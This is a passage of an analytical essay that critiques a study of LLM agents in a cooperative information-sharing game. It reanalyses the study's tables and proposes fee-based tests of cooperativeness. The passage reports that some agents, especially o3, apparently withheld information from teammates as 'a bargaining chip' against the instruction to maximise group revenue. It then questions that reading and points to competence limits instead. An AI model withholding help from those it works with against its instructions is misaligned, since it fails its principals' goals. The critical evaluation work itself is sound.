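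| Model | Tasks, nothing automated | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Fulfilment automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
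| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The design works best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its teams completed fewer than a third of the possible tasks, but 86 per cent when the system made the requests. The agents were evidently sending pieces when asked, and their main weakness was in making requests. The first result alone could have been mistaken for a lack of cooperation.

By contrast, Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini mainly failed to cooperate, by withholding or delaying information. With fulfilment automated, all three completed more than 90 per cent of the possible tasks, so they could request information and submit results. With requests automated, they completed less than 20 per cent.

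They also conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, since o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini. Across the eight models, task completion had a correlation of 0.16 with scores on Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers. With so few models, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

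### Why o3-mini did worse with less to do

The result for o3-mini is hard to explain by unwillingness. Its teams finished about 103 tasks when they had to make their own requests and about 35 when the system made the requests for them. The agents decided what to send in both conditions. If they were willing to send enough for 103 tasks, automating the requests shouldn't have cut output by two thirds.

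| Model | Requests answered, nothing automated | Requests answered, requests automated | Ready tasks submitted, nothing automated | Ready tasks submitted, requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.6% | 76.5% | 95.4% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 65.0% | 95.1% | 70.5% |
| o3 | 60.1% | 61.7% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

Part of the loss came from submissions, which the agents still controlled. A selfish agent would submit a ready task, because doing so earns it $10,000, so failing to submit isn't a way of withholding help. When fulfilment was automated, all three models submitted practically every ready task, so they were able to do it. With requests automated, they may have lost track of information that they hadn't asked for themselves. The number of messages may also have distracted them. Multiplying o3-mini's average messages per task by its completed tasks gives roughly 800 messages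 a game with automated requests, compared with 450 without. Yadav and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

The fall in o3-mini's response rate could matter too, because a task needs four pieces. If each piece arrives with a probability of 0.946, all four arrive 80 per cent of the time, but at 0.765 they arrive only 34 per cent of the time. The rate may not have fallen, though, because an appendix gives 70.5 per cent instead of 94.6 for what appear to be the same games with nothing automated. GPT-5-mini's agents answered a larger share of requests when the system made the requests, yet their teams completed half as many tasks.

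The automated-request condition therefore measures how well agents handle incoming requests while managing their own submissions, which depends only partly on willingness. If submissions were automated too, sending would be the only source of failure. Even then, an agent might want to send a piece and fail, because a valid transfer must include the recipient's label, the exact name of the piece and its value. Neither condition separately tests whether agents can make a valid transfer. The automated-fulfilment condition doesn't require them to, so success there doesn't show that they can.

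Using ten copies of one model also makes withholding harder to interpret. Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's revenue if the other agents' behaviour stays fixed, but an agent might hold one back in the hope of getting something in exchange, or because its partners had ignored its own requests. Placing one model among nine scripted agents that always send what they are asked for would remove both reasons for withholding.

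Yadav and colleagues also varied the length of the game. o3's teams completed 15 per cent of the possible tasks in 10 rounds, 17 per cent in 20 and 25 per cent in 30, so some of their failure may have been a slow start rather than a fixed refusal to help. When the researchers doubled the team to 20 agents, they reported a collapse in the share of ready tasks that agents submitted. But the figures for the larger teams match a different measure, completed tasks divided by the new maximum of 400. On that measure, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 46 to 20 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 from 65 to 51, while the other models changed by about 8 points or less.

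### Instructions, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the original game. *Explicit instructions* told agents to request everything they needed, send information to agents that requested it and submit tasks as soon as they could. A *sharing bonus* paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information, a tenth of a task's value. *Limited visibility* hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the agent's own notes from earlier rounds. The table gives the average number of completed tasks.

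| Model | Original game | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
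| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

The bonus makes sending profitable, so even a selfish agent should send. For o3, it nearly tripled the team's output and worked much better than the explicit instructions. This is the best evidence in the study that o3 could do more than it had been doing and that its own payoff affected its behaviour.

The improvement with the bonus doesn't show that o3 had been unwilling to help. The share of requests it answered rose from 60.1 to 68.6 per cent, but the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 44.6 to 77.4 per cent, even though the bonus paid nothing for submissions. Under the explicit instructions, the share of requests it answered fell slightly, from 60.1 to 56.5 per cent, but its output rose by 83 per cent because it submitted more of its finished work. The bonus and the instructions may both have helped by making the task clearer. Testing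 a sentence that drew the same attention to sending, without offering money, would show how much of the bonus's effect came from the money.

The other two supposedly uncooperative models did better with explicit instructions than with the bonus. GPT-5-mini's output doubled when the prompt spelled out what to do, even though the instructions didn't change the payoffs. Yadav and colleagues describe the model as failing to cooperate in their discussion of automation, but as limited by competence in their discussion of instructions. Limited competence fits this result better, although an agent that neglected a general request to cooperate might still follow a specific order to share.

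The researchers hid the scores to make the game feel less competitive. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, but from a very low starting point, and o3-mini's rose by 29 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell by 15 per cent, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true change could be zero. Because the researchers removed three kinds of information at once, it is unclear whether the gains came from hiding rivals' revenues or from giving the agents less to read.

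### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Yadav and colleagues also collected 8,807 notes in which agents described their thinking, and searched them for phrases about withholding information, bargaining or putting their own tasks first. They found such language in 39.3 per cent of o3's notes, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

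*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may justify a choice after the fact instead of causing it, but still concludes that these notes confirm deliberate withholding by the models it had identified as uncooperative. Its lay summary describes many models as having "refused" to help.

The notes don't support this for o3-mini. Only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained the language of withholding, although its teams averaged just 27 tasks in the runs that supplied the notes. That average differs from the 103 tasks in the main results, so the notes can't all come from the games behind those results.

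The format of the notes weakens the evidence further. Yadav and colleagues describe them as reasoning that agents produce before choosing their actions, but the agents' instructions were to list their actions first and then explain their strategy in a separate field. A language model writes its output in order, so each note came after the actions it explained. The agent may have been accurately reporting an earlier plan, or making up a sensible reason afterwards. The notes could still affect later rounds, because agents saw their earlier notes each time they moved.

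Some of o3's notes point to a misunderstanding. One agent planned to "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Agents kept a copy of every piece they sent, but the prompt never stated this and described sending as a way to "transfer" information. The agent could have worked it out from its own list, where the pieces it had sent still appeared. If it hadn't, it was holding back because it wrongly expected to lose what it sent. The obvious control would be to tell agents that they keep a copy.

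The search can also count harmless sentences. It matches the word "leverage" in any sense, and it counts proposals to swap, even though an agent proposing a swap is offering to send something. A closer test would check whether the same model answered fewer requests on turns when it wrote about bargaining than on its other turns. Changing only the saved notes before the next round would show whether they influence what the agent does.

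### Raising the cost of helping

A task in which helping doesn't reduce an agent's revenue is a good test of whether the agent acts on a group goal, because its own interests don't conflict with that goal. For the same reason, passing the test is weak evidence of how the agent would behave if helping did reduce its revenue. An agent with no concern for its teammates might send every piece because the prompt told it to, and an agent with very slight concern would send as many as one that would sacrifice all its revenue to help.

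A tester could charge the sender a fee $c$ for each piece and raise it step by step. Suppose that a piece is the last one a teammate needs for a $10,000 task, and that an agent values each dollar of the teammate's revenue at $w$ dollars of its own. It should send the piece when

$$10{,}000\,w > c .$$

An agent that pays $2,000 but not $5,000 has a $w$ between 0.2 and 0.5. The instruction to maximise the system's revenue implies a $w$ of 1, so an agent that follows it should pay any fee below $10,000. Running the test with and without that instruction would show whether an agent pays because it was told to or would do so unprompted. Agents that often fail to send pieces even when sending is free should first show that they can send them correctly, or their errors will look like a low $w$.

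*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to measure how much an agent will sacrifice to cooperate. Agents at higher levels of cooperativeness accept larger losses on their assigned objective. The scale also covers agents that accept missed deadlines or worse performance to avoid working with others. Each question includes an answer, such as abandoning the task, that is wrong for a reason unrelated to cooperation. This helps to distinguish misunderstanding the situation from a preference about cooperation.

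The loss in these questions is to the agent's assigned objective and may not be a loss to the agent itself. Choosing an answer is also easier than acting on it over many rounds, as Huynh and colleagues found, so a tester should charge the fee in a game that the agent has to play.
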